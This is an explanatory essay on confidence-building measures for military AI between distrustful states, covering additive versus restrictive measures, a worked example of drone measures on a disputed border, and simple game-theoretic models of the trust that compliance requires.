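# Confidence-building measures for artificial intelligence: adding protocols or restricting behaviour between states that distrust each other

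## What is a confidence-building measure, and why propose one for AI?

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step that states take, alone or together, to reduce misperception, tension and the risk of unintended conflict. Examples include a telephone line between two capitals, advance notice of a military exercise, and an invitation to a rival's officers to watch it. Armed forces are now bringing artificial intelligence (AI) into surveillance, planning and weapons, and researchers, diplomats and staff at AI companies have proposed similar measures for it. They worry that an AI system that malfunctions, or that a rival misunderstands, could start a fight that neither government wanted.

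### Definition and origins

The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) provides the usual definition of confidence-building measures (CBMs): "planned procedures to prevent hostilities", avert escalation, reduce military tension and build trust between countries. Officials agree on these procedures before a crisis, unlike a conciliatory speech that may calm one already under way. UNODA's *Military confidence building measures*, a catalogue for governments that want to design their own, lists measures ranging from hotlines and shared calendars of manoeuvres to joint mine clearance and the covering of ships' guns. Some add a protocol, and others restrict what forces do. Their immediate purpose is to correct states' mistaken beliefs about each other's motives. Over time, UNODA expects steadier relations to make it easier to limit arms.

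States used confidence-building measures for centuries before they had a name for them. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The term entered diplomacy only with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states agreed to tell one another about major military activities. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Puscas traces the idea's later use in biology, cyberspace and outer space.

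### Treaties, norms, arms control and verification

A treaty creates legal obligations, whereas a CBM is usually politically binding at most, meaning that a government has publicly committed to it but is not legally required to comply. Even so, Puscas reports stern political reactions when states abruptly stopped voluntary reporting that they had kept up for decades. Governments disagree about how CBMs relate to treaties. In UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, Pakistan and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, have insisted that CBMs must not replace a treaty. Britain argued in 2023 that a treaty could not reduce risk by itself, and that states would need CBMs to put one into practice.

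A norm is a shared expectation about how states ought to behave, such as that militaries should test their AI systems properly. But a defence ministry that sends its rival a description of its test procedures every January has adopted a CBM. The two can overlap. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre list promoting norms as a possible CBM. They also warn that a state can damage a norm by declaring support for it while plainly acting against it.

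Horowitz and Scharre distinguish CBMs from arms control, which they define as agreeing not to develop, field or use certain weapons. Arms reduction goes further and cuts what states already hold. A CBM such as giving notice of military exercises lets a government keep its whole arsenal. The categories overlap here too, since UNODA's catalogue of CBMs includes limits on the number of weapons in use.

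Verification means gathering evidence to judge whether another party is keeping a commitment. It can accompany a treaty or a CBM. Many CBMs involve no verification, but some, such as inspection visits, consist almost entirely of it. In 2013, a UN expert group on outer space recommended that states ask of any measure who should do what and when, and then who could confirm that it had been done and how.

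### The security dilemma

Suppose countries A and B share a disputed border and neither wants war. A fears a raid and moves a missile battery forward. B's generals see the battery but cannot tell whether it is there to defend A's territory or to support an attack, so they send a brigade to the border. The brigade gives A's government more reason to fear a raid, so it sends more troops.

Political scientists call this the security dilemma. As defined in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), policies that make one state safer tend to make others less safe, so states struggle to act even on interests they share. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* adds that, as a result, states with fundamentally compatible goals can still end up in competition and at war.

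Jervis modelled the problem as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Cooperation becomes more likely when being cheated does little harm, cheating brings little gain, mutual cooperation brings large benefits, mutual defection is harmful, and each side expects the other to cooperate. The dilemma also eases when defence has the advantage over attack and when outsiders can tell defensive forces from offensive ones.

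A confidence-building measure (CBM) works by changing what states expect of each other. If state A tells state B beforehand that an artillery battery is being deployed for an exercise and will leave on Friday, B can check whether it leaves. CBMs don't help much against a government that wants war, because the other side is right to fear it.

CNAS sees the same logic in the testing of military AI. If a ministry believes its rival is about to field a new system, it feels pressure to shorten its own tests, and the rival sees this and does the same. Horowitz and Scharre feared a "race to the bottom" on safety, though they considered talk of an AI arms race overblown in 2021, when military spending on AI was still modest. Their evidence is by analogy. Similar pressure may have hastened the use of poison gas in the First World War, and it appears to have added to accident risk in self-driving cars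 and airliner autopilots.

### Four dangers

CBMs for AI are meant to reduce the dangers of accidents, inadvertent escalation, misread intentions and proliferation. Puscas gives the fullest account of these dangers in *AI and International Security*, an earlier UNIDIR report that divides them into risks of the technology and risks to global security.

| Group | Risk | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
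| Risks of the technology | Safety | The system fails with no attacker involved, for instance because conditions differ from its training data |
| | Cybersecurity | An attacker steals, corrupts or disables the model |
| | Human–machine interaction | Operators trust the system too much or too little |
| Risks to global security | Miscalculation | Leaders act on a wrong reading of a rival or a battlefield |
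| | Escalation | A conflict widens or intensifies, whether or not anyone meant it to |
| | Proliferation | AI helps more actors to obtain dangerous weapons, or itself spreads as software |

The groups overlap, as one of the report's scenarios shows. An army flies a surveillance drone along a tense border. The drone navigates partly by camera, in case the other side jams its satellite positioning, and engineers have trained the navigation software on footage from real and simulated flights. The vision system fails over a clutter of mountains, lakes and villages, and the drone flies into the neighbour's airspace. Nobody ordered it to cross, but the neighbour's air-defence officers have no way of knowing that, and they may have very little time to decide whether they are seeing a fault, a probe or the start of an attack.

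The accident itself comes from brittleness, the engineering term for software's tendency to perform well within certain bounds and fail abruptly outside them. People can make the problem worse. The report describes friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot, an American air-defence system that could mistake an aircraft for a missile. The fault had come up in operational training, but nobody corrected it or wrote it into the training protocols. The operators, whom investigators did not find negligent, had trusted the system "without question".

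Escalation is accidental when it follows from a misstep or a malfunction, as with the drone. It is inadvertent when a state deliberately does something it thinks is harmless but the other side considers a serious escalation. For example, an army might send autonomous patrol boats into waters where it has always sent crewed ones, and find that its neighbour regards unmanned armed boats as new and much more threatening. A telephone call afterwards helps with an accident, but to avoid inadvertent escalation the two sides need to have discussed beforehand which acts each would consider serious.

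States risk misreading each other's intentions even when an autonomous system works as designed. CNAS asks whether a government should take such a system's attack on its troops as a signal from the enemy's leaders or as a mistake. Governments already face that question with human soldiers, who do not always do what their leaders want. Autonomy adds doubt because even the commanders who deployed the system may not have foreseen what it would do, and they cannot call it back if the communication link is down.

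CBMs are least suited to the problem of proliferation. AI may help people develop weapons of mass destruction, and AI software is easy to copy and repurpose. Some of these people belong to armed groups that will never join information exchanges between defence ministries. The United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026), an interim report by the Secretary-General, notes that existing measures are largely designed for dealings between states and do not always suit threats from other actors.

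The evidence on how likely these risks are is so far mostly scenarios and analogies. Puscas acknowledges that accidental wars have been rare, because leaders in tense moments have more often than not looked for a way out. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024), in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, noted that the reported use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine did not appear to have provoked sharper retaliation than remotely piloted drones had. The counter-argument is that the restraint in past crises came from people, and that machines fighting at their own speed would leave people less time to exercise it. By July 2026 the United Nations board was describing the risks of miscalculation and escalation from military AI and related technologies as "acute and novel". That is an expert body's judgement, and I would not expect a measurement to exist before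 the first serious incident.

### Three features of AI that complicate agreements

AI is a general-purpose technology, which CNAS compares to the computer or the internal combustion engine rather than the missile. Developers can adapt one base model to summarise intelligence reports, label satellite images or automate parts of a cyber operation, and the same model may also answer customer complaints for an airline. An observer can therefore infer very little about a government's plans from the fact that it has a model, which, as Shoker and colleagues point out, makes it easier for the government to lie about them. AI's range of uses also makes the subject of an agreement hard to define. In 2026 the United Nations board was still asking whether CBMs for military AI should address safety, security or both, which actors they should cover, and what outcomes they should prevent.

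AI is also hard to observe from outside. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but two drones that look identical may run quite different software. CNAS expects rivals' relative strength to become harder to judge as military capability moves into software, though it allows that AI might instead improve intelligence-gathering so much that military power becomes easier to see. Nuclear powers do not disclose how far they have built AI into the command and control of their weapons, and Puscas concludes that outsiders cannot fully assess it. Even a state's own engineers often cannot trace why a machine-learning system produced a given output.

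Private companies build most AI, at least among the most capable general models. During the Cold War, governments negotiated CBMs about equipment that their own armed forces held. Today, a defence ministry may know less about a model than the company that trained it. Shoker and colleagues, two of whom worked at OpenAI, want AI laboratories included in the discussions, along with academics and civil society. OpenAI has an obvious interest in being included, but the United Nations board, which has no such interest, also calls for better ways to build trust between states and companies and to draw on the companies' technical expertise.

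### Evaluation and red teaming

Nearly every proposal to share information about AI mentions two kinds of testing, evaluations and red teaming. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how safely it behaves. It may be a multiple-choice exam, a simulation or a set of puzzles, and testers can compare the results across models. In red teaming, people deliberately probe a model for harmful capabilities and failures by trying to think like someone with bad intentions, and they record what they get it to do. In 2023 several AI companies and the White House let visitors to DEF CON, a hackers' convention in the United States, try red teaming on the companies' models.

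Shoker and colleagues argue that without such tests, governments can bluff about their systems or understate them, and have no shared facts to argue from. Test results also describe what a model does while revealing relatively little about how its makers built it, so a government risks less by sharing them than by sharing designs.

Disclosure may also help after an incident. In the drone example, if the owner had told its neighbour a year earlier that the navigation software was unreliable over broken terrain, its claim of a malfunction would be easier to believe. But the same disclosure would also give cover to a government that sent the drone across on purpose.

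Both methods give only partial information. Testers learn how a model responds to the prompts they think of, but today's large models have far more possible behaviours than any team has time to explore. A model is also only one component of a weapon, and connecting it to sensors, communications and other software can create new vulnerabilities. A system that keeps learning after deployment may no longer behave as it did when it passed the test. When Puscas surveyed the field in 2023, specialists had not agreed on best practice for testing military AI.

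## What separates an additive measure from a restrictive one?

In March 2024, Shoker and colleagues called a confidence-building measure additive when states choose to adopt new protocols or behaviours, and restrictive when they choose to limit their behaviours or capabilities. A hotline is additive, and a cap on the number of missiles near a border is restrictive. With AI, a government that shares its test results takes on a new practice but can still build and field whatever it likes, while one that promises to keep AI out of some class of weapon gives something up.

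Shoker and colleagues distinguish additive from restrictive measures in a single sentence and offer no criterion for telling them apart. They hardly needed one, since the measures they propose, chiefly exchanges of test results, are additive. A criterion becomes necessary once somebody claims that one kind suits distrustful rivals better, because checking that claim requires agreement on which measures belong to which kind.

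### Actions to take and actions to avoid

In July 2024 Puscas published a fuller typology for UNIDIR. She collected CBMs from biology, cyberspace, outer space and conventional forces and sorted them into actions to take and actions to avoid. The actions to take are either transparency measures or cooperation measures. Transparency measures give other states information, for example through a glossary of national cyber terms, data on research laboratories, a warning that a satellite is about to manoeuvre, or a visit to a launch site. Cooperation measures set up contact or joint work, such as points of contact, consultations, and training for countries with fewer specialists. The actions to avoid are constraint measures, the UN's name for restrictive ones.

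The two sets of terms match closely, with actions to take corresponding to additive measures and constraints to restrictive ones. Puscas's division of additive measures into two kinds is useful because they carry different risks. A state that describes its laboratories gives away information that a rival might exploit, whereas nominating a contact officer reveals little more than contact details.

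Puscas lists dozens of actions to take, but her actions to avoid all come from one source, the Vienna Document. This is an agreement on military openness among the states of Europe, North America and Central Asia. Its 1999 version allowed each state no more than one exercise in three years involving over 40,000 troops or 900 battle tanks. Puscas observes that states have promoted constraints less often in multilateral talks than in bilateral or regional ones, and have often tied them to a duty to notify.

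UNODA's catalogue of military CBMs is also weighted towards additive measures. As Puscas summarises it, four of its five headings (communication, observation, training and cooperation) contain mostly additive measures, and the fifth contains constraints. Exercises appear under two headings because a state can announce or limit them. In an earlier framing paper, Puscas wrote that CBMs generally need not limit how a country develops or adopts AI.

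### Capability, behaviour and legal force

People also sort CBMs by subject and by legal force, and both are easy to confuse with the additive/restrictive distinction. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Transparency and Confidence-Building Measures* (2013), a consensus report on outer space by experts from 15 countries, including China, Russia and the United States, separates measures that deal with capabilities from those that deal with behaviours. Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence*, applies that division to military AI, counting arms control, data exchange and verification agreements as capability-based, and crisis hotlines and structured dialogues as behaviour-based.

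Measures on the same subject can differ in whether they require a government to give anything up. Romansky's capability class includes both arms-control agreements, under which a state goes without certain weapons, and data exchanges, under which it keeps all its weapons and describes them. Shoker and colleagues may confuse readers on this point, because they mention capabilities only when defining restrictive measures. A yearly report on how many drones a country owns is about capabilities, but it is additive because it does not limit how many the country may own.

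Whether a measure is legally binding is separate from whether it is additive or restrictive. The UN space experts limited their study to voluntary measures but noted that existing space treaties contain several mandatory ones. Politically binding commitments fall between the two. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) uses that term for the commitments in the Vienna Document.

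The following table crosses the three divisions. Most of the examples come from outer space, where states have tried nearly every combination.

| Kind and subject | Voluntary or politically binding | Legally binding |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, capabilities | Reporting military spending on space | Registering satellites with the UN (1975 convention) |
| Additive, behaviour | Announcing a rocket launch in advance | Warning others at once of a danger to astronauts (Outer Space Treaty, 1967) |
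| Restrictive, capabilities | Not being the first to place weapons in space (policy of several states since 2004) | Placing no weapons in space (draft treaty only) |
| Restrictive, behaviour | Limiting the number of very large exercises (Vienna Document) | Limiting naval activity in international waters (US–Soviet agreement, 1972) |

The entries on weapons in space show that a voluntary restriction can have much the same content as a binding one. A state that keeps its own pledge and a state that obeys a treaty would both leave their weapons on the ground, at least until a rival put its own in space. The pledge would be easier to abandon. As Shoker and colleagues note, a government can revoke a CBM to protest at a competitor's behaviour, while leaving a treaty usually takes formal notice and a waiting period. These entries also fall between limits on what a state does and limits on what it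 has, because a state that puts a weapon in orbit then has one there.

### Measures that add and restrict at once

Advance notice of military exercises, one of the oldest CBMs, is harder to classify as additive or restrictive than a hotline or a missile cap. A government that agrees to give six weeks' notice of any large exercise takes on the task of writing and sending the notice, but it also gives up the freedom to hold one at shorter notice. Puscas acknowledges that a measure that encourages states to announce troop movements implicitly discourages unannounced ones. Losing that freedom may matter, because commanders use surprise drills to test whether their troops are ready, and an attacker can use one as cover.

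The Vienna Document makes advance notice a condition of holding very large exercises. A state could not hold an exercise of more than 40,000 troops in 2014 unless it told the other states by 15 November 2012 and listed the exercise in its calendar a year later. The document puts this rule in its chapter on constraints, although a state can satisfy it just by giving both notices on time. It also leaves some room for surprise, since a state that holds an exercise without warning its own troops need not invite foreign observers unless the exercise lasts more than 72 hours.

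Human review of an AI system's decisions is also hard to classify. Suppose an air-defence battery's software can detect an incoming object and fire within four seconds, and the government agrees to have an officer confirm each target first, which takes twenty seconds. This adds a step to a procedure, but it also prevents the battery from firing within four seconds, and against a fast missile the delay might decide whether the crew survives. If the government instead required an officer to approve the routes that an AI system plans for supply lorries, it would lose almost nothing.

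A code of conduct may contain both additive and restrictive measures. Puscas suggests one for autonomous weapons that could define "rules of the road", clarify red lines for deployment and set out ways to avoid unintended escalation. A navy might follow a rule of the road by signalling to nearby ships that its patrol boats have no crew, and observe a red line by keeping those boats out of a disputed strait. It therefore makes more sense to classify each clause separately than to label the whole code.

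### Classifying by wording

In Puscas's typology, a measure counts as a constraint only if its original wording explicitly promotes a limit on capabilities or behaviour, not if someone later reads a limit into it.

Two people who apply this rule to the same document will usually reach the same answer, and neither has to know what any army was planning. The rule also keeps the restrictive class from including nearly every measure, since almost any promise to do one thing rules out doing another. The wording may matter politically too, because a defence minister will probably find it easier to tell parliament that the country will share its plans than that it has accepted limits on its forces.

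A drafter can change a measure's class without changing its content. The same rule can be written as an action to take ("Each state will give six weeks' notice of large exercises") or an action to avoid ("No state will hold a large exercise without six weeks' notice"), and an army that obeys one version also obeys the other.

Some texts contain both additive and restrictive wording. Under the heading "Notification of intentional orbital break-ups", the United Nations experts first said that countries should avoid deliberately destroying spacecraft where this creates long-lived debris. They then added that a country which finds a break-up necessary should inform others who may be affected, and should do it low enough that the fragments soon leave orbit. The paragraph therefore restricts both the destruction itself and its altitude, but Puscas lists it as a notification, among the transparency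 measures. She seems to have gone by the heading, though a reader who went by the opening sentence would have classed it as restrictive.

The Vienna Document is the only entry in Puscas's list of constraints, partly because states have agreed to few of them and partly because her rule excludes any limit that a text only implies. She does not claim that the list is exhaustive. She may well be right that constraints are less common in multilateral talks, but the list cannot show how much less common they are.

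Puscas also allows that a measure's type can change depending on how states carry it out. In her example, a government publishes information on how its lawyers review AI-enabled weapons, which is a transparency measure. If it also helps other countries carry out their own reviews, the measure becomes a cooperation measure too. Both types are additive, but an additive measure could also become restrictive in practice. A ministry that has promised to publish its reviews might stop buying weapons whose reviews would look bad. The promise would then limit the ministry's arsenal even though the text contains no limit.

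### Classifying by lost options

A second test, which none of these authors proposes, is whether a government's forces could still do everything they could do before if it complied fully with the measure. If they could, the measure is additive. If compliance closes off an earlier option, the measure is restrictive to that extent. Rewording the measure cannot change the result, because an army loses the option of a surprise exercise under either version of the six-week rule.

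It is clearer to apply the test only to what the forces can do, and to note separately what the government reveals. Any disclosure gives up a little secrecy, so if keeping a secret counted as an option, every transparency measure would be restrictive. A yearly report on how a ministry tests its AI systems is then additive, even if rivals learn a good deal from it. Hotlines and training courses are additive too. Advance notice of exercises is additive in its wording but partly restrictive in its effect, as is human review in the air-defence battery.

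How restrictive a measure is depends on who signs it. A requirement to give six weeks' notice of exercises doesn't restrict an army that plans them a year ahead, but it greatly restricts one that relies on snap drills. If the measure is voluntary, the restriction lasts only as long as the government chooses to comply, though leaving may have political consequences.

Outsiders can rarely apply the options test with confidence, because they would need to know what an army could have done, and armies keep much of that secret. Negotiators also have a reason to exaggerate what their own side is giving up. Puscas's rule is better for compiling a catalogue, because anyone can read the text. The options test is more useful for predicting whether a government will sign and what it will want in return.

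### One border measure, drafted both ways

Countries A and B share a disputed border, and both patrol it with autonomous surveillance drones. They want to prevent a stray drone, like the one in UNIDIR's scenario, from starting a fight. Their diplomats could draft the measure as an addition:

> Each state will tell the other, at least 24 hours in advance, of any flight by an autonomous drone within 20 kilometres of the border, giving its time, route and type. Each state will report at once, over an agreed telephone line, any such drone that stops responding to its operators.

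They could also draft it as a restriction:

> Neither state will fly an autonomous drone within 20 kilometres of the border.

The notice rule requires only a duty officer, a form and a telephone staffed at night, but the delay it imposes is a bigger burden. If A's sentries hear engines across the valley at dusk, A cannot send an autonomous drone to look until the following evening, so even the additive draft restricts A a little under the options test. It also reveals a lot to B, whose officers will know after three months of notices which valleys A watches and at what hours, and can move equipment through the others. In return, when one of A's drones strays across, B's air-defence crew can match it to a flight that A announced the day before, and A's duty officer may already be on the telephone.

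Under the exclusion zone, A reveals almost nothing to B because it sends no schedules. But A can no longer watch the last 20 kilometres with autonomous drones, and has to use towers, satellites or piloted aircraft, which B might shoot down. In return, A gains time if a drone loses its way. At 100 kilometres an hour, the drone would take twelve minutes to get from the edge of the zone to the border. Under the notice rule, it might have been patrolling one kilometre from the border, and would then cross in 36 seconds. B also has less to interpret, since any autonomous drone inside the zone is there by mistake or in breach of the agreement.

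Both drafts depend on the word "autonomous". Shoker and colleagues point out that autonomy is a spectrum with no agreed definition, and they suggest the definition itself as a subject for early CBMs. Until A and B agree on one, the ambiguity weakens the exclusion zone more than the notification draft. A commander who is unsure whether a drone counts as autonomous can announce the flight anyway, which only requires a form. Under the exclusion zone, the same caution would require him to ground a drone he may need, so he has a motive to decide that it doesn't count. B's officers cannot see what software is steering the drone, which is one reason why a limit can be harder to verify than an added practice.

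The diplomats could drop the word and exclude every uncrewed aircraft. B could then check compliance more easily, but both sides would lose their remotely piloted patrols too. Or they could go ahead without a definition. Puscas reports that delegates at a UNIDIR workshop in May 2024 recalled that states had developed CBMs for outer space without defining a space weapon. But the outer-space measures she lists all require states to do something, and a vague term generally does less harm in measures of that kind.

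Either draft can also be worded to look like the other kind of measure. "Neither state will fly an autonomous drone near the border without 24 hours' notice" sounds like a limit, but it restates the notice rule. "Each state will install a software boundary in its drones" sounds like a new safety practice, but if the engineers set that boundary 20 kilometres from the border, A and B have agreed to the exclusion zone.

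A and B might do better to combine the drafts, as states have often done by tying constraints to notification. They could ban autonomous drones from the last five kilometres before the border and require notice of flights in the next fifteen. A would regain most of its view, but would have to send B schedules again. A stray drone at the edge of the smaller zone would reach the border in three minutes, which leaves time for a telephone call if someone is ready to make it.

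## Why would rivals who distrust each other accept a voluntary measure?

Shoker and colleagues argue that confidence-building measures can attract states even when each side thinks the other would probably exploit its compliance, because the measures are voluntary and adaptable. A government gives up little by joining and needs no vote in its legislature. It can suspend the measure in protest if its rival misbehaves, and the two sides can revise the measure as the technology changes. Once both are practising it, each receives information about the other and comes to expect continued compliance.

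The claims about joining and leaving explain why a wary government might sign. Whether signing makes anyone safer depends on the claims about information and expectations, which are harder to defend.

### Joining and revising

OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, a university research group, held a workshop on CBMs for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: Workshop Proceedings* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) records the participants' argument that CBMs save time and money because fewer parties need to bargain. The participants also argue that a government unwilling to stake its full credibility on a treaty may still try a voluntary measure, and that a small measure can later lead to formal rules.

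Having fewer parties reduces bargaining more than making a measure voluntary does. A treaty can involve only two states, and sixty have endorsed the voluntary American declaration on responsible military use of AI. The other claims are older. Lipson's *Why are some international agreements informal?* (1991, reprinted in Simmons and Steinberg's *International Law and International Relations*, 2007) found that governments choose informal agreements to act quickly and quietly, to avoid the political obstacles of ratification, and to keep the freedom to revise or renounce them.

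Ratification can be a serious obstacle to a treaty, which in the United States needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 took eight years to complete, and negotiators spent seven on SALT II, a 1979 agreement on nuclear missiles and bombers that the Senate never approved. A president can start exchanging notifications with a rival much sooner. But the next administration can easily drop a practice adopted without the legislature.

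An informal text can still be exact. The Helsinki Final Act contains sixty pages of detailed provisions and a plain statement that it is not a treaty. Scholars call commitments of this sort soft law. In another article in the same volume, Abbott, Keohane and colleagues explain that agreements can vary separately in how far they oblige states, how precisely they define what states should do, and how far outsiders may interpret them. A and B, the two states with the disputed border, could therefore specify the hours, distances and drone types in their flight notices as carefully as in any treaty, and keep the right to change them next year.

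That right is especially useful for AI. The workshop participants note that developers often discover what a model can do only by testing it after training, so nobody can write a complete list of dangerous capabilities in advance. This matters to negotiators because, as Lipson explains, states hesitate to accept long, inflexible bargains when new technology might turn either side into the loser. The superpowers' arms treaties avoided this problem by covering only known weapons for a fixed period. This worked because weapons took years to build and each side could watch the other building them. AI software changes faster and is harder to watch, which by Lipson's reasoning favours informal agreements, or at least very short-term ones.

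### How much trust compliance requires

A simple model shows how little trust some measures need. State A must decide whether to comply with a measure, and believes that B will comply with probability *p*. Let *g* be what A gains by complying rather than defecting if B complies, and let *c* be what A loses by complying alone. The expected advantage of complying is then

*pg* − (1 − *p*)*c*.

If *g* is above zero, complying pays whenever *p* is at least *c*/(*c* + *g*).

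Of the two drafts of the border measure, the exclusion zone brings A the larger gain if both states comply, say 2, because a stray drone has to travel much further before it causes trouble. But if A grounds its drones near the border and B does not, B can watch A's positions while A can no longer see B's, a loss of, say, 8. A should then comply only if it thinks B is at least 80% likely to do the same. The rule on flight notices brings a smaller gain, say 1, but sending notices alone uses a duty officer's time and reveals a few patrol routes, a loss of perhaps 0.25. A should therefore comply with this rule if it thinks B is at least 20% likely to do so.

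Suppose A thinks there is a 50% chance that B will comply. A can then expect to lose 3 from the exclusion zone and gain 0.375 from the notices. If A trusted B less and put the chance at 30%, the notices would still be worth sending.

These numbers are invented, and other numbers can reverse the ranking:

| Measure | *g* | *c* | Lowest *p* at which complying pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion zone for autonomous drones | 2 | 8 | 0.80 |
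| Flight notices | 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Flight notices that reveal a gap in A's defences | 1 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Pledge not to field a weapon A has little use for | 1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Limit on a technology that A expects to win a war with | −3 | 8 | None |

The threshold depends only on the ratio of *c* to *g*. The exclusion zone offers A twice the gain of the flight notices but exposes it to 32 times the loss. Additive measures often have a lower ratio, because a state can add a practice without changing its forces. But an additive measure that reveals an important secret can require as much trust as a ban. States need almost no trust to accept a ban on something none of them wants.

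B also has a threshold. If its army relies on snap drills, B might accept a rule requiring advance notice of drills only if it is at least 80% confident that A will comply, even if A would accept the same rule at 20%. Since each state's willingness to comply depends on what it expects of the other, the same two states might end up both complying or both ignoring the measure. A public announcement helps by giving both of them a reason to expect compliance.

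The right to leave lowers the threshold because it shortens the time a state can be exploited. Suppose that a year of mutual compliance is worth 2 to A, and that A loses 0.5 for each month it complies alone. If A can leave after one month, its loss is 0.5 and its threshold again 20%. If a treaty keeps it in for twelve months, the loss is 6 and the threshold 75%. In practice states can also withdraw from treaties, as Lipson stresses, but doing so does them more political damage than leaving a voluntary measure.

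But B can leave as easily as A, so A has less reason to count on B. Lipson considers informal agreements less reliable than treaties because they put less of a state's reputation at stake. If easy exit cut A's estimate of B's compliance from 70% to 50%, A would still accept the revocable version, since 50% is above its 20% threshold, and refuse the treaty, since 70% is below its 75% threshold. Trading reliability for easy exit is worse when a measure's benefits arrive only after years of compliance by both sides.

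### When complying never pays

If *g* is zero or less, no amount of trust makes complying the better choice for A, because A gains at least as much by breaking the rule even when it is sure that B will comply. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma that Jervis used to model the security dilemma. Making the measure easy to join and leave does not change A's choice.

Some people expect advanced AI to create this situation. A commentary in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, notes that some nuclear weapons agreements rest partly on each side accepting that it is vulnerable to the other. An AI race that might give the winner a lasting monopoly may offer no such basis for restraint. A government that expects to win such a race has little reason to limit itself, and one that expects to lose has a strong reason to cheat. The workshop proceedings report a similar argument from France's Defence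 Ethics Committee, which in 2021 advised continuing research into autonomy in weapons partly because France might have to defend itself against enemies who used autonomous weapons.

The objection applies mainly to restrictions on whatever the states are racing to build. Two governments that both expect to win a race could still both benefit from preventing a malfunctioning drone from starting a war in the meantime. *International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer, 2010) finds that non-binding commitments work well enough when states mainly need to coordinate. For example, if two states both want to know which number to call about a lost drone, neither gains by giving the wrong one.

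A state may comply even when it would gain from cheating now, because cheating could end the future benefits of mutual compliance. Suppose that state A would gain 2 by cheating this year, that each later year of mutual compliance is worth 1 more to it than a year without the measure, and that state B will stop complying for good once it catches A. If A values each year at nine-tenths of the year before, the future benefits it would lose are worth 9 today, so it complies. If it values each year at only half the year before, they are worth 1, so it cheats. This reasoning holds only if B can detect the cheating, and a missing flight notice is much easier to detect than a secret training run.

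Lipson uses the same reasoning to conclude that promises of every kind are weakest when states need them most, because governments care far more about the present when war or an economic crisis looms. This applies to treaties as well, so it is not an argument against voluntary measures in particular. But a state relying on a CBM to protect it during a crisis should not assume that the other side will value its own reputation as highly as it did in calmer years.

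### Cheap signals and costly ones

The argument so far takes A's estimate of B as given. Advocates of CBMs hope that practice will raise it, so that two states that begin with flight notices can later agree on limits. But the listener may learn nothing from a promise that requires no sacrifice, which game theorists call cheap talk. The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) that states can reassure one another with costly signals, gestures that would require too great a sacrifice from a state planning to exploit the other.

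Flight notices are a weak signal by this standard. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to be peaceful, wanting only to avoid accidents, or aggressive, planning to seize the valley. A peaceful B would send notices 95% of the time. An aggressive B would send them 90% of the time, because they are easy to send and help hide its plans. A notice should therefore raise A's estimate that B is peaceful from 50% to about 51%. Pulling drones back from the border would be a stronger signal if a peaceful B would do it with probability 80% and an aggressive B with probability 20%. Seeing the drones leave should then raise A's estimate from 50% to 80%.

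So distrustful states are willing to join because the measure requires little of them, but this also limits what they learn about each other's intentions. Receiving 26 notices would raise A's estimate from 50% to 80% only if each were independent evidence. An aggressive government that decides to keep up appearances in January will probably still be doing so in June, in which case the twentieth notice adds almost nothing to the first.

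Flight notices are useful even if A learns nothing from them about B's intentions, because A's air-defence crew can still match a stray drone to an announced patrol. In the model, this benefit is part of *g*, and A receives it without having to trust B more. "Starting small" may therefore prevent accidents without bringing the two states any closer to agreeing on an exclusion zone.

Compliance is also a stronger signal when it is harder to keep up. Telling a rival about a missile launch is routine in peacetime, but during a war it gives something away, so a government has more reason to stop. Shoker and colleagues point out that Russia kept sharing information about missile launches with the United States after invading Ukraine, and suggest that continuing a measure in tense times reassures the other side. Russia's continued sharing is some evidence that Moscow still wanted to avoid a nuclear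 misunderstanding, but little evidence of its aims in Ukraine.

In *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures* (1996), Marie-France Desjardins questioned whether CBMs improve relations at all. Governments whose relations are already improving find it easier to agree on CBMs, so an observer who later sees many measures and few crises may credit the measures with a change that had other causes.

A good compliance record does not by itself show that an agreement changed what a state did. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, writing about international regulation in 1996, argued that states often comply well because they have written agreements that require little more than they would have done anyway. CBMs may be particularly prone to this, since their advocates recommend them for requiring little. If B's army already planned its exercises a year ahead, it could keep a perfect record of giving six weeks'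 notice without changing its plans.

Better evidence would come from measures that states adopted while relations were still bad, or kept up after compliance had become inconvenient. Even then, an improvement in relations might have another cause, such as a change of leader. But the case for flight notices requires only that they make a stray drone less likely to be shot at, even if relations don't improve. Desjardins's doubt is a stronger objection to the hope that a series of small measures will by itself make rivals trust each other enough to disarm.

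### What disclosure gives away

In the third row of the table above, flight notices expose a gap in A's defences. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) identifies this kind of problem as the main obstacle to limiting arms. The paper models a bargain between a state that might arm in secret and a rival that might respond by attacking or by building weapons of its own. Both could save money and lives by agreeing that the first state will not arm. For the deal to last, the rival must be able to watch closely enough that it would probably catch cheating, but it must not learn so much that it would do better to attack or to build weapons aimed at the weak points it has seen.

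A deal is possible only if some level of monitoring would catch cheating without revealing too much else. In the model, if inspectors could confirm that a base held no banned missiles without learning anything else of military value, the two sides would always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. In reality, inspectors who visit the base may also learn where its guards stand and which of its aircraft cannot fly.

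Coe and Vaynman find the problem in three very different settings, including Iraq before 2003. Iraq had no banned weapons left to hide, but it obstructed inspectors because it believed the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections then failed to reassure the outside world, which contributed to the war. The arms races in the three settings account for almost 40% of military spending over the past two centuries, though this doesn't show that the problem caused that spending.

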